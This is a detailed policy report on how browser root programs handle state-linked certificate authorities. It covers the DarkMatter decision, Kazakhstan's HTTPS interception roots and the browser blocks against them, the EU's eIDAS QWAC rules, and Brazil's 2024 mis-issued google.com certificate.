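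On 30 January 2019, Reuters reported that former American intelligence operatives had hacked the phones and computers of activists, journalists and foreign officials for the UAE. It said the operation, called Project Raven, had moved from a US contractor to DarkMatter in 2016. The Intercept had already described the company's efforts to recruit foreign hackers for state surveillance. DarkMatter denied the accusations and said its work was defensive.

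Wayne Thayer, who managed Mozilla's CA program, opened a public discussion about DarkMatter in February. The Electronic Frontier Foundation urged browser makers to reject the company, arguing that a firm in the surveillance business should not be able to vouch for websites. Nobody produced a forged certificate or any other evidence that DarkMatter had used its CA for interception.

Participants found that, because of a software setting, DarkMatter's certificate serial numbers effectively contained 63 bits of random data, when the Baseline Requirements called for at least 64. The same setting had affected several other CAs, and Apple, Google and GoDaddy found that they had issued more than a million such certificates between them. DarkMatter had no known mis-issuance of the dangerous kind, and its minor fault was no worse than those of companies that remained trusted.

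In July 2019, Thayer decided that the risk to Firefox users was too great. Mozilla blocked DarkMatter's intermediates and refused its roots. Thayer also recommended rejecting any application from DigitalTrust, the related company taking over the CA business. Mozilla allows CAs to appeal such decisions. Reviewers considered whether it had been reasonable to find the press reports credible, and the decision stood.

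### Whether Mozilla punished DarkMatter without an offence

Critics of the decision said that Mozilla had punished DarkMatter for something it might do in future, on the basis of newspaper articles with anonymous sources. DarkMatter had followed the published procedure, paid for the audits and answered questions. If that was not enough, an applicant could not know in advance what would be. Critics also saw a danger of prejudice, because American and European CAs operate in countries whose intelligence agencies intercept traffic on a large scale, and Mozilla did not exclude them for that.

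Mozilla had once asked for stronger proof, when it expected CNNIC's accusers to produce a forged certificate. Under that standard, DarkMatter would have kept its intermediate certificates.

The older standard is a poor fit for the risk, however. A forged certificate used against a few dissidents may never reach anyone able to recognise it. Chrome required Certificate Transparency in 2019, but Firefox did not until 2025, so Firefox users would have had no protection from an unlogged certificate. If Mozilla had waited for an offence, it might have had no evidence until someone had been harmed. Refusing a root also differs from a criminal penalty, because no company has a right to sign for every website. Blocking the existing intermediates was harsher, since it affected customers who already relied on them.

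The accusation of inconsistency is weaker than it looks, because Reuters had reported that DarkMatter, the company that ran the CA, also ran the hacking. That report linked the company to particular conduct, even though the conduct did not involve certificates. The critics would have had a much better case if Mozilla had refused every company in the UAE.

Later events supported Thayer's judgement. In 2021, three former members of the US intelligence services and military agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges over hacking for a UAE company, which press reports identified as DarkMatter. The agreement showed that the reports Mozilla relied on in 2019 were substantially right about the hacking, though it did not prove that DarkMatter would have forged certificates.

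### Judging the signer as well as its conduct

A rule based on conduct gives every CA the same notice and leaves less room for prejudice, but it takes effect only after a CA has broken its obligations. A rule based on the signer's identity can prevent the first violation, but it also excludes some CAs that would have behaved well.

Mozilla now considers both a CA's conduct and its affiliations. Its *Root Inclusion Considerations* lists reasons to refuse a CA or remove one already in the store, including lying about a problem and deliberately breaking the policy. Another reason is having good grounds to suspect that the CA's owners or operators have close links to a company that deals in spyware, covert network surveillance or cyber espionage. This provision would cover DarkMatter even if it had never issued a bad certificate.

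Government links mostly belong to a second category, which Mozilla weighs together and does not treat as decisive one by one. The concerns include:

- the CA is associated with a government that has forced people to install its root, or has used the CA's certificates for interception;
- an owner or funder of the CA also backs a vendor of surveillance software;
- the CA has ties to a government with a score below 50 for internet freedom or on the Corruption Perceptions Index, and cannot show that it has measures against corruption;
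- the CA uses a shell company or an acquisition to hide its relationship with a government.

The corruption test applies to many countries, since about two thirds of those on the index score below 50. A CA in one of them can address the concern by getting an anti-corruption certification such as ISO 37001. But that standard deals with bribery, and an official could forge a certificate on a minister's orders without taking a bribe.

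The wording also fits poorly when a ministry runs the CA directly. The provision on surveillance refers to ties with a "company", but a public agency may belong to the same government as an intelligence service, which is not a company. The clearest rule therefore fits a private contractor like DarkMatter better than the state that hired it. Mozilla could still refuse a ministry's CA, because it bases decisions on the risk to typical users and reserves the right to act for reasons not on the list.

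### Microsoft's rules in 2026

In October 2025, Microsoft moved the official text of its program rules to the software-hosting site GitHub, where later changes are recorded publicly. That text supersedes the older pages and binds every CA in the program. In March 2026, *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation* (Goodley, 2026) summarised four proposed changes: shorter lifetimes for roots, separate roots for separate purposes, definitions of suspect code, and public disclosure of incidents. None of them altered the choice between a standard and an equivalent audit.

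The disclosure proposal is the most important of the four for state signers. Under the 2015 rules, a CA had to notify Microsoft by email within 24 hours of an incident. Microsoft could then demand a list of every mis-issued certificate, make the CA pay for an outside investigator, or reject its audit and order a new one. The CA's final report had to explain why it had failed to detect the incident itself and why it had given any conflicting information. These questions would have suited the Indian case well, but the rules had CAs send their answers only to Microsoft.

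Under the 2026 proposal, CAs must report all incidents publicly on Bugzilla, including minor and procedural ones. Goodley gave 1 April as the starting date, but the same timetable had Microsoft publishing the final policy on 15 April. Microsoft's *Security Incident Response Requirements* count any mis-issued certificate as an incident, so a government CA would have to report even a single forged certificate.

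The CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026) records an exception: Goodley said that a CA should instead email Microsoft if a report contained sensitive information that could not be public. A company might use this exception for an unfixed security flaw, but a government could plausibly use it for much more, since Google withheld part of the French certificate chain in 2013 to protect details of the state's security systems. The exception's effect will depend largely on whether Microsoft lets a CA withhold a few details or the whole report.

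Microsoft also planned a stage called "Audit Integrity" for the second half of 2026. In a preview of that stage, Goodley mentioned identifiers for roots, automated issuance and an approved list of Certificate Transparency logs, but no specific change to audits, and gave no sign that Microsoft would stop accepting equivalent audits.

### More detail from auditors

The root programs share the Common CA Database (CCADB), whose rules apply across their separate policies. The proposals in *Further Improving the CCADB Policy and Incident Reporting Guidelines (FEEDBACK REQUESTED)* would have made auditors disclose their sampling methods for audit periods beginning on or after 15 January 2027. Readers would then have known how many certificates an auditor had examined.

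At the March meeting, Tim Crawford of the audit firm BDO objected that CAs have many kinds of records to sample and that auditors might not be able to confirm the total from which each sample came. Chris Clements of Google recommended dropping the requirement until the programs could define it better, and Dustin Hollenback of Apple agreed. The proposals also encouraged auditors to comment on public incident reports but did not require it, so an auditor could still avoid criticising a paying client.

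Mozilla's detailed controls reports go further. In April, Wilson listed them only as something Mozilla might request, but the new policy Mozilla later published requires them for audit periods starting on or after 1 July 2027. Mozilla expects to read them only when it has a reason, such as an incident or an application.

There will be a long wait for the first detailed reports. If a CA's audit year begins on 1 July 2027 and the usual three-month deadline applies, its report will be ready by about the end of September 2028. The requirement would not cover a CA's audit year that begins a month earlier, on 1 June 2027, so that CA's first report would cover the year ending in May 2029 and arrive that August. Apple has proposed a similar report, which CAs would have to keep ready and hand over within 30 days of a request, according to CA/Browser Forum minutes. Apple also wants to approve every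 new CA certificate that an outside organisation will operate. That check would have applied to CNNIC's arrangement with MCS.

Whether these measures reach a state signer depends on which stores contain its root and which audit it has chosen.

| Measure | State signers it reaches |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's limit to government domains | Those in the Windows store that use an equivalent audit |
| Microsoft's public incident reports | All in the Windows store, except for sensitive information |
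| Mozilla's checks on ownership and government ties | Those in Mozilla's store or applying to join it |
| Mozilla's detailed controls reports | Those in Mozilla's store with roots trusted for websites |
| Apple's proposed controls reports and approvals | Those in Apple's store |

A government CA that is only in the Windows store and uses an equivalent audit would not have to produce a detailed report for anyone. Its own government would still decide who was qualified to audit it, and outsiders would have to rely on the domain limit and the CA's willingness to report its own incidents. This group is unlikely to grow soon, because Microsoft was not accepting new CAs in early 2026, but the pause does not affect government CAs that Windows already trusts.

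## Kazakhstan and the European Union: when a state can require trust in its signer

A root program can punish a CA because the CA needs the browser maker's consent, but a government can try to do without that consent. Kazakhstan told people to install its national root on their own devices and used it to intercept their traffic. The European Union passed a law obliging browser makers to recognise certain certificates from CAs that its member states supervise. These policies differ in kind because Kazakhstan ran an unaudited interception scheme, whereas the EU regulates a market in which public and private CAs undergo audits and can lose their status.

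### Kazakhstan's requests to Mozilla

In November 2015, Kazakhstan amended its communications law to require internet providers to use a "national security certificate" for traffic to and from foreign websites. State-owned Kazakhtelecom, the country's largest provider, announced a start date of 1 January 2016. Ivanov forwarded the company's notice to the CA/Browser Forum in *Kazahstan will setup MITM goverment SSL CA root from 01.01.2016* (2015). *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020) reports that the government dropped the plan after several organisations sued.

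At about the same time, the government asked Mozilla to add a national root to Firefox. Mozilla's case file lists a government agency as the applicant and the purpose as making online public services easier to use. With the root in Firefox, providers could have intercepted traffic without asking customers to install anything.

Wouters (2016), in *Nation State MITM CA's ?*, asked whether Mozilla should instead block the Kazakh certificates so that nobody could choose to trust them. Peter Bowen noted that the applicant had only planned a WebTrust audit and appeared to be a super-CA. He wanted Mozilla to treat it like any other incomplete application. Gervase Markham called this the "lowest-effort way to punt". He doubted that Kazakhstan would ever get the audit, and wanted "very careful words with their auditor" if it did.

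Bowen thought that an interception scheme could not honestly pass an audit, because it has no way to validate control of the domains it signs for. But he could imagine a state cheating by using its control of the network to alter the web pages and domain records that a CA looks up, so that it appears to control any website. An auditor might then find a record of a successful check behind every forged certificate.

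Another participant, Jakob Bohm, suggested limiting the root to Kazakh domains, since people might need the root to pay their taxes. Wouters objected that Firefox would then help the state intercept traffic to those domains without users' consent. Mozilla did not accept the root.

A second application, seifullina_a's *Add Root Certification Authority of the Republic of Kazakhstan (root.gov.kz)*, named the State Technical Service, a non-profit body managed by the government, as the operator. It still had no auditor. The applicant cited an online survey in which 57.14 per cent of respondents supported adding the root to browsers. That figure matches four sevenths, so there may have been only seven respondents. Mozilla closed this application too.

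### The interception of July 2019

On 17 July 2019, Kazakh providers began telling customers to install a root certificate called Qaznet Trust Network. The mobile company Tele2 cited the communications law in a text message and warned that devices without the certificate would have trouble reaching some websites. On 18 July, a user reported the interception on Mozilla's Bugzilla under the title *MITM on all HTTPS traffic in Kazakhstan*.

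The system worked much like an office interception device, but inside a national network. A browser begins an encrypted connection by sending the website's name, which at the time was normally unencrypted. Equipment in Kazakhtelecom's network read the name and, if it was on a list of targets, replaced the website's certificate with a forgery.

Sundara Raman and colleagues found that the equipment reacted to connections in either direction, so they could study it from abroad without putting Kazakh citizens at risk. They identified 6,736 web servers in Kazakhstan with valid certificates and connected to each one, naming google.com or facebook.com as the website they wanted. The servers had nothing to do with Google or Facebook, but if a connection crossed the interception equipment, the equipment could send back a certificate signed under the Qaznet root.

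| Where the test connections started | Servers for which a forged certificate came back | Share of the 6,736 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 459 | 7% |
| A rented server in Kazakhstan | 1,598 | 24% |

These are shares of the tested servers, not of people's connections. The researchers asked some of the targeted companies how many users the interception had affected, but none could share data. In a smaller test, only two of 52 measurement probes in the country received forged certificates. All the affected paths crossed Kazakhtelecom's network, including many that led to other providers.

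The researchers also tested the 10,000 most popular websites and found that 37 domains triggered the interception. Twenty belonged to Google, seven to Facebook, seven to the Russian internet company Mail.ru, and the rest to Twitter and two smaller sites. Providers had told customers that the certificate would protect them from fraud, hacking and illegal content. Sundara Raman and colleagues concluded that the list, which was mostly email, messaging and social networks, fit surveillance better than protection, although they could not see what the government did with the decrypted data.

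The government ran the system intermittently over 21 days and shut it down on 7 August. It called the interception a pilot and said it would use the system again if there was a threat. Until 19 July, the forged certificates used 1,024-bit keys, which are short enough that another state might have been able to break them. This put people who installed the root at risk from foreign intelligence services as well as their own government.

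### Why blocking the root worked

Nobody physically forced people to install the root, but without it they could not open most of the targeted websites when the equipment intercepted their connection. Those sites were configured so that browsers would not let users click past a certificate warning.

People who installed the government's root certificate lost the usual protections. Browsers normally accept roots that users add themselves, and Chrome exempts those roots from both pinning and its Certificate Transparency rule. Mozilla's *Protecting our Users in Kazakhstan* warned that users were trusting a CA that "doesn't have to follow any rules".

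On 21 August 2019, Mozilla and Google made an exception for the Qaznet root, and their browsers began to reject it even if the user had installed it. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome users in Kazakhstan* (2019), the company added the root to the list of revoked certificates that it sends to Chrome. It also added the block to Chromium's source code, on which several other browsers are built. EFF reported that Apple's Safari blocked the root too.

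From then on, people who had obeyed the instruction would get the same error as those who had not. Providers could still make a website unreachable, but they could no longer use this root to read traffic from the main browsers. A handful of foreign companies controlled the software on citizens' devices that the scheme depended on. They blocked the root two weeks after the interception had ended, too late to protect anyone during the pilot. Sundara Raman and colleagues urged the companies to respond faster next time.

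### The replacement roots

The government tried again in December 2020, during an exercise called "Information Security Nur-Sultan-2020". Users received messages telling them to install a certificate, this time from a new root. OONI, a group that measures internet censorship, quotes Ramil Bektemirov of the State Technical Service in its study *Kazakhstan*. His agency was apparently the same body that had applied to Mozilla. He said that about 70 per cent of the country's traffic was encrypted and that finding prohibited content in it would be impossible without interception.

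On 18 December 2020, Erwin and Wilson announced in *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan* that Mozilla, Apple, Google and Microsoft would all block the new root. The government then replaced it. Firefox's blocklist entry identified the root by its issuer's name and serial number, so a new root with a different serial number got past the block until Mozilla added that one too. The fourth Kazakh entry dates from January 2021, when Wilson requested it in *Add the regenerated version of the Kazakhstan MITM root to OneCRL*. Mozilla had added the seventh by June 2021, and it added the tenth in 2024 after a user filed the report that became *Add New Kazakhstan Root Certificate to OneCRL*.

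The start dates on five of these roots fall within three hours on 28 February 2020. OONI suspected that the government had made a batch in advance and used a new one whenever browsers blocked the last. The government could also have backdated them. Either way, it can easily make a new root, but it cannot use it to read traffic until citizens install it. Browser makers can block another root much more easily than a government can persuade a whole population to install one again.

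The interception continued on a different set of targets. OONI's measurements from 2021 to 2024 found forged certificates for 14 domains on 19 networks. Most of the domains were Russian-language news and discussion sites, and the others included Pinterest and the file-sharing site RuTracker. The intermediates that signed the forgeries were valid for only 75 days, and the government let one expire in November 2021 and did not put a valid one into use until August 2023. For those 21 months, even people with the right root installed got an error, so whatever its purpose, the system was blocking websites more than it was reading their traffic.

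### What a determined state could try next

A government could require people to use a browser that accepts its root. In the 2016 discussion, Kai Engert warned that people who chose to comply with an interception law would find software that let them do so. A state could speed this up by distributing its own browser or by making shops install one on every phone they sell. It could also pressure a CA that browsers already trust to issue forged certificates, but Chrome's logging requirement would make them hard to hide.

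Alternatively, a state can collect only what encryption leaves visible. According to Jasalash.kz's *Интернетті бақылау қауіпсіздік пе, жеке өмірге қол сұғу ма?* (2026), an order from Kazakhstan's National Security Committee, in effect since 15 November 2026, extends a central traffic management system to mobile operators and hosting companies. The order does not require people to install a root certificate. Without one, the system can often reveal which websites someone visits, but not what they write there. No browser maker can stop a state from routing traffic this way.

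### Russia's national root

Russia introduced a national root in 2022, after sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine led foreign CAs to stop serving some Russian websites. It was mainly a fallback for certain state services until June 2026, when the CA GlobalSign began revoking Russian certificates and thousands of sites lost their padlock icon within a week, according to Antipov's *Нужно ли устанавливать сертификат Минцифры*. CNews' *Рунету объявили войну. Начались массовые отзывы цифровых сертификатов у российских сайтов* (2026) linked the revocations to new CA/Browser Forum requirements. In July, the digital ministry urged people to install the national certificates, warning that bank and shop websites might otherwise stop opening in foreign browsers (Вечерняя Казань's *Минцифры советует установить российские сертификаты безопасности на гаджеты* (2026)).

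Russians therefore have an ordinary reason to install the root, which Kazakhs mostly lacked, but the state could also use it for interception. Browser makers blocked the Kazakh roots because Kazakhstan was using them for interception. Blocking the Russian root as a precaution would cut people off from their own banks, even if the ministry had never forged anything. Each revocation by a foreign CA makes such a block more harmful and gives more people a reason to trust the state's signer.

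### Qualified certificates and their supervisors

The EU's interest in website certificates began with consumer protection and trade. Its 2014 regulation on electronic identification and trust services, known as eIDAS, created the qualified website authentication certificate, or QWAC. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) explains that QWACs were meant to let users verify which organisation is behind a website. An ordinary certificate may show only that the applicant controls the domain.

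A CA that wants to issue QWACs must first pass an audit by a conformity assessment body, an accredited auditor that the CA pays. The supervisory body in its member state then decides whether to grant it qualified status, and can later withdraw it. The CA must be audited again at least every two years. Each state publishes a trusted list of its qualified CAs, and a CA on one country's list counts as qualified throughout the EU. Croatia's list, for example, includes the state-owned CA Fina (Unmitigated Risk, 2025).

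The original Article 45 of eIDAS, preserved in the UK's legislation archive as *Requirements for qualified certificates for website authentication* (2020), set requirements for the certificates but none for browser makers, so a CA could have qualified status without being in any root store.

### What the revised Article 45 requires

The revised regulation has been in force since 20 May 2024. Its amended article, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Requirements for qualified certificates for website authentication* (2024), requires browser makers to recognise QWACs and display the identity information in a user-friendly way. Small companies are exempt during their first five years as browser makers. Under the article, QWACs are not subject to any mandatory requirements beyond those in the regulation.

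Article 45a, a companion provision, forbids browser makers from taking measures that conflict with this duty, except in cases of security breaches. The process differs from an ordinary root program's at almost every step.

| | Ordinary root program | QWACs under Articles 45 and 45a |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits the CA | The browser maker | The national supervisory body |
| Grounds for acting against certificates | Any, including who owns the CA | Substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity in identified certificates |
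| Whom the browser maker must notify | Nobody, under this regulation | The Commission, the supervisory body, the certificate's holder and the CA |
| Who reviews the decision | The browser maker | The supervisory body, which investigates |

A browser maker can therefore act first and explain afterwards, as Google did with the French and Indian certificates, as long as it sends its reasons in writing without undue delay. If the supervisory body investigates and does not withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end its measures. This is formally a request, but a browser maker that ignored it would risk breaking the duty to recognise QWACs.

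The exception in Article 45a covers concerns about identified certificates, not the general character of a CA. Mozilla refused DarkMatter because of what the company was reported to have done outside its CA business, and that reason would be hard to use under the exception.

The supervisory body also judges a CA that it approved, and sometimes that CA belongs to the same state. India's regulator had a similar conflict of interest in 2014. The European procedure is somewhat better because the Commission and the certificate's holder also receive the complaint, which would make it harder for a national authority to hide a failure.

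### The objections and the Commission's answer

While lawmakers were negotiating the text in 2023, browser makers and hundreds of security researchers warned that it could force browsers to accept CAs that root programs would refuse. A government that controlled such a CA could intercept the traffic of people in any member state. Critics also feared that the ban on additional requirements would stop browsers from requiring Certificate Transparency log entries.

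Mozilla also objected to the product itself. According to *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web*, on Bozho's tech blog, Mozilla's position paper argued that a QWAC was essentially an extended validation certificate, which browsers once marked with a green address bar. The commentator at Unmitigated Risk says those certificates misled users. In 2017, a researcher legally registered a company called Stripe, the name of a well-known payments firm, and obtained an extended validation certificate for it. The certificate was accurate, but a customer who saw the name would have thought the site belonged to the payments firm.

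The same commentator doubts the audits because many conformity assessment bodies are general IT auditors with little specialist knowledge of certificates. He also claims that most major real-world interceptions trace back to European CAs, but his list supports this poorly because it leaves out the Indian and Chinese cases. His point about auditors is more serious, because if they miss a fault, the CA stays on the trusted list and browser makers must keep recognising its QWACs unless they can point to a breach.

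The Commission's answer is that recognising a certificate's identity information is different from relying on it for encryption. A recital in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) says that the rules do not affect browser makers' freedom to ensure web security, check domains and encrypt traffic by the technology they consider most appropriate. It also allows a QWAC to be bound to another certificate. In the European standard for this arrangement, the browser does roughly the following:

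1. It checks the website's ordinary certificate against its own root store and refuses the connection if the check fails.
2. It fetches a statement, signed with the QWAC's key, that lists the fingerprints of the website's ordinary certificates.
3. It checks the QWAC against the trusted lists and looks for the ordinary certificate in the statement.
4. If everything matches, it displays the organisation's name.

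This separation removes most of the interception risk, because a state CA that forged a QWAC for google.com would still need an ordinary certificate that the browser accepted. A forged or mistakenly issued QWAC could still help a fraudster put a bank's name on a fake website.

A website can also use a single QWAC for both identity and encryption. The Commission interprets the law as allowing a browser to refuse the encrypted connection in that case if the CA is not in its root store. Critics still worry because this freedom appears in recitals, which help courts interpret EU law but cannot override its articles. Article 45 does not define "recognise", so a supervisory body could argue that a browser which rejects the connection has not recognised the certificate.

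The industry has not pushed for that interpretation. Bitkom's *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025), a position paper from a German association of digital companies, says that CAs should not have to join browser root stores to issue QWACs. Bitkom also supports logging QWACs in Certificate Transparency logs once Europe has its own logs and standards. Until then, outsiders could not reliably find a wrongly issued QWAC, especially one used only for identity.

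### The rules in late 2026

The European Commission was supposed to name the technical standards for QWACs by 21 May 2025. It published a draft on 4 September and took comments until 2 October, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. It adopted the implementing regulation on 16 December 2025, and the regulation entered into force on 6 January 2026.

The final text has separate standards for QWACs used outside browsers, such as those that banks and payment companies use to identify themselves to one another. Bitkom had asked for this because the draft put existing payment certificates at risk. For browsers, the regulation names one ETSI standard, TS 119 411-5, which covers both bound and standalone certificates.

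As of early December 2026, these standards do not yet apply. They take effect on 6 January 2027, a year after the regulation entered into force. The delay is meant to give auditors time to check the qualified CAs against them.

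## Brazil, 2024: a certificate for google.com from a national root

In November 2024, the Brazilian company Certisign signed a certificate for google.com. Windows accepted it because Certisign's intermediate certificate chained to Brazil's national root, which Windows trusted. A Google subsidiary had ordered the certificate, and Google apologised for the confusion after commentators suspected another interception certificate like the French one. The certificate still broke the rules, and neither Certisign nor the federal agency that ran the root explained why in the public incident report.

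### One root and many issuers

ICP-Brasil, the national certificate system, dates from 2001. A management committee of ministries and outside representatives writes its rules. The National Institute of Information Technology (ITI), a federal agency, holds the root keys and signs an intermediate certificate for each organisation it licenses. These licensed CAs include private ones, like Certisign, and state-owned ones, like SERPRO, the federal data-processing service. They check applicants and sign their certificates.

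Under this arrangement ITI is a super-CA, like India's CCA, because ITI licenses other CAs without guaranteeing that they follow the Baseline Requirements or Mozilla's policy. Mozilla treats this as a warning sign and refuses such applicants unless they improve. If Certisign signs a bad certificate, ITI can say that it only granted the licence, and Certisign may have made no commitments to the browser maker.

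As in India, Mozilla therefore wanted the licensed CAs to apply separately. In 2019, renatosen wrote on behalf of the state press of Paraná, whose website certificate was producing browser errors. Mozilla replied that Certisign could apply to have its own intermediate trusted directly, and Certisign did apply. Firefox would then trust Certisign without trusting ITI's root, and Mozilla could later remove Certisign without affecting the other licensed CAs.

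ITI still tried to get the whole root included. In 2020, its employee Caricatti asked Mozilla, in *Add Autoridade Certificadora Raiz Brasileira root certificate*, to include v10, a root ITI had created only for website certificates. Another participant objected that ICP-Brasil had a long history of mis-issuance and asked what had changed. Caricatti answered that ICP-Brasil had no record of incidents involving its CAs, and that v10 would serve the government's gov.br portal, which had 80 million users. Ben Wilson of Mozilla read the root's practice statement and found many things lacking, and Mozilla put the request on hold because ITI was a super-CA. Microsoft had already added v10 to the Windows store in August 2020, according to its notice of that month's changes, *2020 年 8 月部署通知*.

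### Brazil gives up public website certificates

By 2024, ITI had come to much the same conclusion as Mozilla. In *Descontinuidade de emissão de certificados do tipo SSL/TLS para identificação pelos navegadores*, a briefing for the management committee, ITI explained that international rules assumed a hierarchy under a single organisation. ICP-Brasil had many organisations, so ITI did not think it could provide the governance that WebTrust and the CA/Browser Forum required. Website certificates also made up only 0.02 per cent of ICP-Brasil's valid certificates, and website owners could get equivalent ones elsewhere, sometimes free.

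ITI had started winding down these certificates in April, when it strongly advised the CAs under v10 to stop issuing them. It also told the central federal purchasing office to stop requiring them in tenders. On 7 August, the committee voted to end them, with ten in favour and one abstaining, according to the Comitê Gestor da ICP-Brasil's *Ata de Reunião Ordinária* (2024). Its coordinator put the volume at about 200 a year. The finance ministry's representative supported the change but worried that public bodies would need time to adapt their systems and find the money.

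The resolution barred new certificates for public websites and let existing ones expire over the following year. It kept v10 for closed systems such as the Brazilian Payment System (SPB), in which banks and payment companies deal with one another. ITI argued that these systems did not depend on browsers, because the participants knew and authenticated one another.

The resolution changed what licensed CAs were allowed to sign, but Windows still trusted v10 as a root for websites. A certificate meant for the payment system could therefore still work for a public website if Certisign issued it in the ordinary technical form. By ITI's own reasoning, the closed systems would have lost little if Microsoft had withdrawn that trust. A participant in the later incident discussion asked whether ITI had requested the withdrawal, and nobody answered.

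### Discovery and the interception theory

Google's routine monitoring found the google.com certificate in the public Certificate Transparency logs, and someone at the company concluded that Certisign had issued it in error. Hochstrasser reported the mis-issuance on Mozilla's Bugzilla, in *ICP-Brasil*, and asked Mozilla to consider it when evaluating the Brazilian root. Google could detect this certificate from the logs alone, whereas in the French, Indian and Chinese cases it apparently noticed a forged certificate only after one had reached a Chrome browser.

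Andrew Ayer, who follows CA mis-issuance, called the certificate "presumably-unauthorized" in a post quoted on 2 December in *Microsoft-Trusted ICP-Brasil Certificate for google.com* (2024). He warned that it could be used to intercept Google traffic from Microsoft's Edge browser and other Windows programs. Chrome and Firefox were safe because they use their own root stores. A blog post went further, calling it a likely interception certificate. Kohler forwarded that warning in *Another CA Fails the Turing Test?* to a security mailing list at RWTH Aachen University in Germany.

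Their suspicion was reasonable at first, because Google normally gets certificates from its own CA and ICP-Brasil had supposedly stopped serving public websites three months earlier. On 4 December, Microsoft (2024) blocked the certificate in Windows and Edge. Mozilla also added it to Firefox's blocklist, although Firefox would have rejected it anyway because it didn't trust any root above it.

### What Google said

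The holder listed in the certificate was Google Pay Brasil Instituição de Pagamento, a payment company. A participant in Hochstrasser's discussion found a Brazilian business report that connected the company to Google. Another explained that the company was authorised to start payments in SPB, and that a Google Wallet service probably needed the certificate for transactions such as Pix instant transfers.

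Google then posted that an "internal miscommunication" had led it to mistake a legitimate request for an error. It apologised and promised a postmortem. Google's explanation is strong evidence against the interception theory, because Google would have been the victim and had no obvious reason to excuse a forger. An impersonator would also have needed the certificate's private key, which the subsidiary presumably held. Nobody offered evidence that anyone else had it.

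Google's explanation was short. One participant asked whether the company had intended the certificate to work for google.com in ordinary browsers. Another guessed that Google had chosen a broad name to avoid listing each of its payment servers. The incident report contains neither an answer from Google nor its postmortem.

### Why the certificate was still mis-issued

The Baseline Requirements bind the CA regardless of who places the order, so Google's apology did not clear Certisign. Hochstrasser had run the certificate through zlint, a program that compares certificates with the technical rules. It found three errors:

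- the certificate allowed a use of its key that the rules do not permit for that type of key;
- the CA had failed to mark the field that controls whether a certificate can sign others as critical, meaning that software must not ignore it;
- the parts of the holder's name were in the wrong order.

Anyone can confirm these errors by running the program on the published certificate. None of them would have helped an attacker much, but Certisign could have caught all three by running the same check before signing. Another participant found similar problems in other certificates that the same intermediate had signed in 2024.

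Hochstrasser's second point was that google.com had a CAA record naming only Google's own CA. Domain owners publish these records to list the CAs that may issue certificates for their domains, and every public CA must check them before signing. If the record was in place when Certisign looked, Certisign should have refused the order until Google changed the record, even though the customer belonged to Google. Hochstrasser checked only afterwards and conceded that this was not hard proof, though he was very confident that the record had not changed. Google seems unlikely to have briefly authorised a Brazilian CA, but only Certisign could show what it found at the time.

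No one established how Certisign had confirmed that its customer controlled google.com. The company's name on the certificate does not replace that check, because a payment subsidiary can have the same owner as a domain without having authority over the domain.

One participant also believed that Certisign had signed with the wrong intermediate. It had used one for extended validation website certificates, although it had another named for SPB. The participant thought that using the SPB intermediate would have followed both the practice for payment certificates and ICP-Brasil's new policy. This is plausible and fits the names of the two intermediates, but neither Certisign nor ITI confirmed it.

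Someone else defended the certificate by saying that only authorised members of the payment system were supposed to accept it. The reply was that the Baseline Requirements still applied unless something in the certificate technically enforced that limit. This is right, because a rule about who should accept a certificate doesn't stop a browser from accepting it, just as CNNIC's contract could not limit what its test certificate did in a browser.

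### No answer from the issuer

Participants repeatedly asked Certisign to respond. One said that a CA should acknowledge such a report within 24 hours, and another asked whether anyone from the company was reading. No reply from Certisign appears in the discussion. When Google promised a postmortem, a participant found it strange that the customer would investigate, because only the issuer could explain what had happened to the CAA check.

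Mozilla had little power to demand an explanation. Neither ITI nor Certisign had a certificate in Firefox's store, so Mozilla could only count the silence against their applications for inclusion. Ben Wilson considered the incident relevant to ITI's application. Microsoft did have the power to demand an explanation, but in 2024 its rules had CAs report incidents to it by email, so Certisign may have given Microsoft one that nobody else saw. In February 2025, Mozilla noted that Certisign had apparently revoked the certificate, and it closed the report without an analysis from the issuer.

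### What Microsoft already knew

Ayer wrote that he had emailed Microsoft in 2021 about problems under this root. More evidence became public in November 2022, when Ben Wilson opened *Public Discussion of SERPRO's CA Inclusion Request* (Wilson, 2022). SERPRO wanted Mozilla to trust its intermediate beneath v10. Wilson listed SERPRO's annual WebTrust audits and said he had no further questions.

Within a day, Ayer and another participant, Kurt Seifried, had found dozens of certificates that no working domain check could have approved. Some had a full web address, including "https://", where the domain name should have been. Others were for the single word "Benner", for internal names ending in ".intra", or for "Extrato Selic - Producao", which looks like the label of a banking application. Seifried searched only about 600 certificates.

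Lucia Castelli replied for SERPRO that any CA makes mistakes when it starts, and that SERPRO had added controls after each one. She said the root CA also pointed out errors in SERPRO's certificates. If so, ITI was watching, but certificates with web addresses in place of names still appeared in December 2020 and again in May 2021. Castelli also said that SERPRO issued only for .br domains. Seifried then produced a SERPRO certificate for btgpactual.com. Cynthia Revström, another participant, suspected that the system would sign whatever text an applicant entered.

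SERPRO's failures were a warning about ITI, which supervised both SERPRO and Certisign, though they do not prove that Certisign was careless. Ayer concluded that Microsoft "clearly don't care". Microsoft may have had unpublished reasons, such as avoiding disruption to Brazilian public services, but with some 200 website certificates a year the disruption would have been small.

Microsoft's response in December 2024 was also the narrowest one available. It blocked the google.com certificate, which did not stop Certisign from signing another one. Microsoft had explained in a presentation to the CA/Browser Forum that it can reject a root's new certificates for a single purpose, such as websites. This would have suited v10 well, because older website certificates could have stayed valid until they expired and the root could have kept its other uses.

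The logs did not fully protect Windows users either. According to Microsoft (2025), Windows was then only testing its own check for log timestamps and would later let individual programs choose to enforce it. A program that relied on Windows without such a check could have accepted a certificate that was not in any log.

### Which audits covered the issuer

The root passed an ordinary commercial audit. In *Independent Assurance Report*, Moreira Associados Auditores Independentes (2024) gave ITI a clean WebTrust opinion for the year to 8 September 2024. The firm signed it on 5 December, the day after Microsoft's block. The audit period ended before Certisign signed the google.com certificate, but a later period would not have helped much, because the audit covered seven root certificates, including v10, and none of the licensed CAs. The auditor examined ITI's controls for approving requests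 from those CAs, but not how Certisign checked its own customers.

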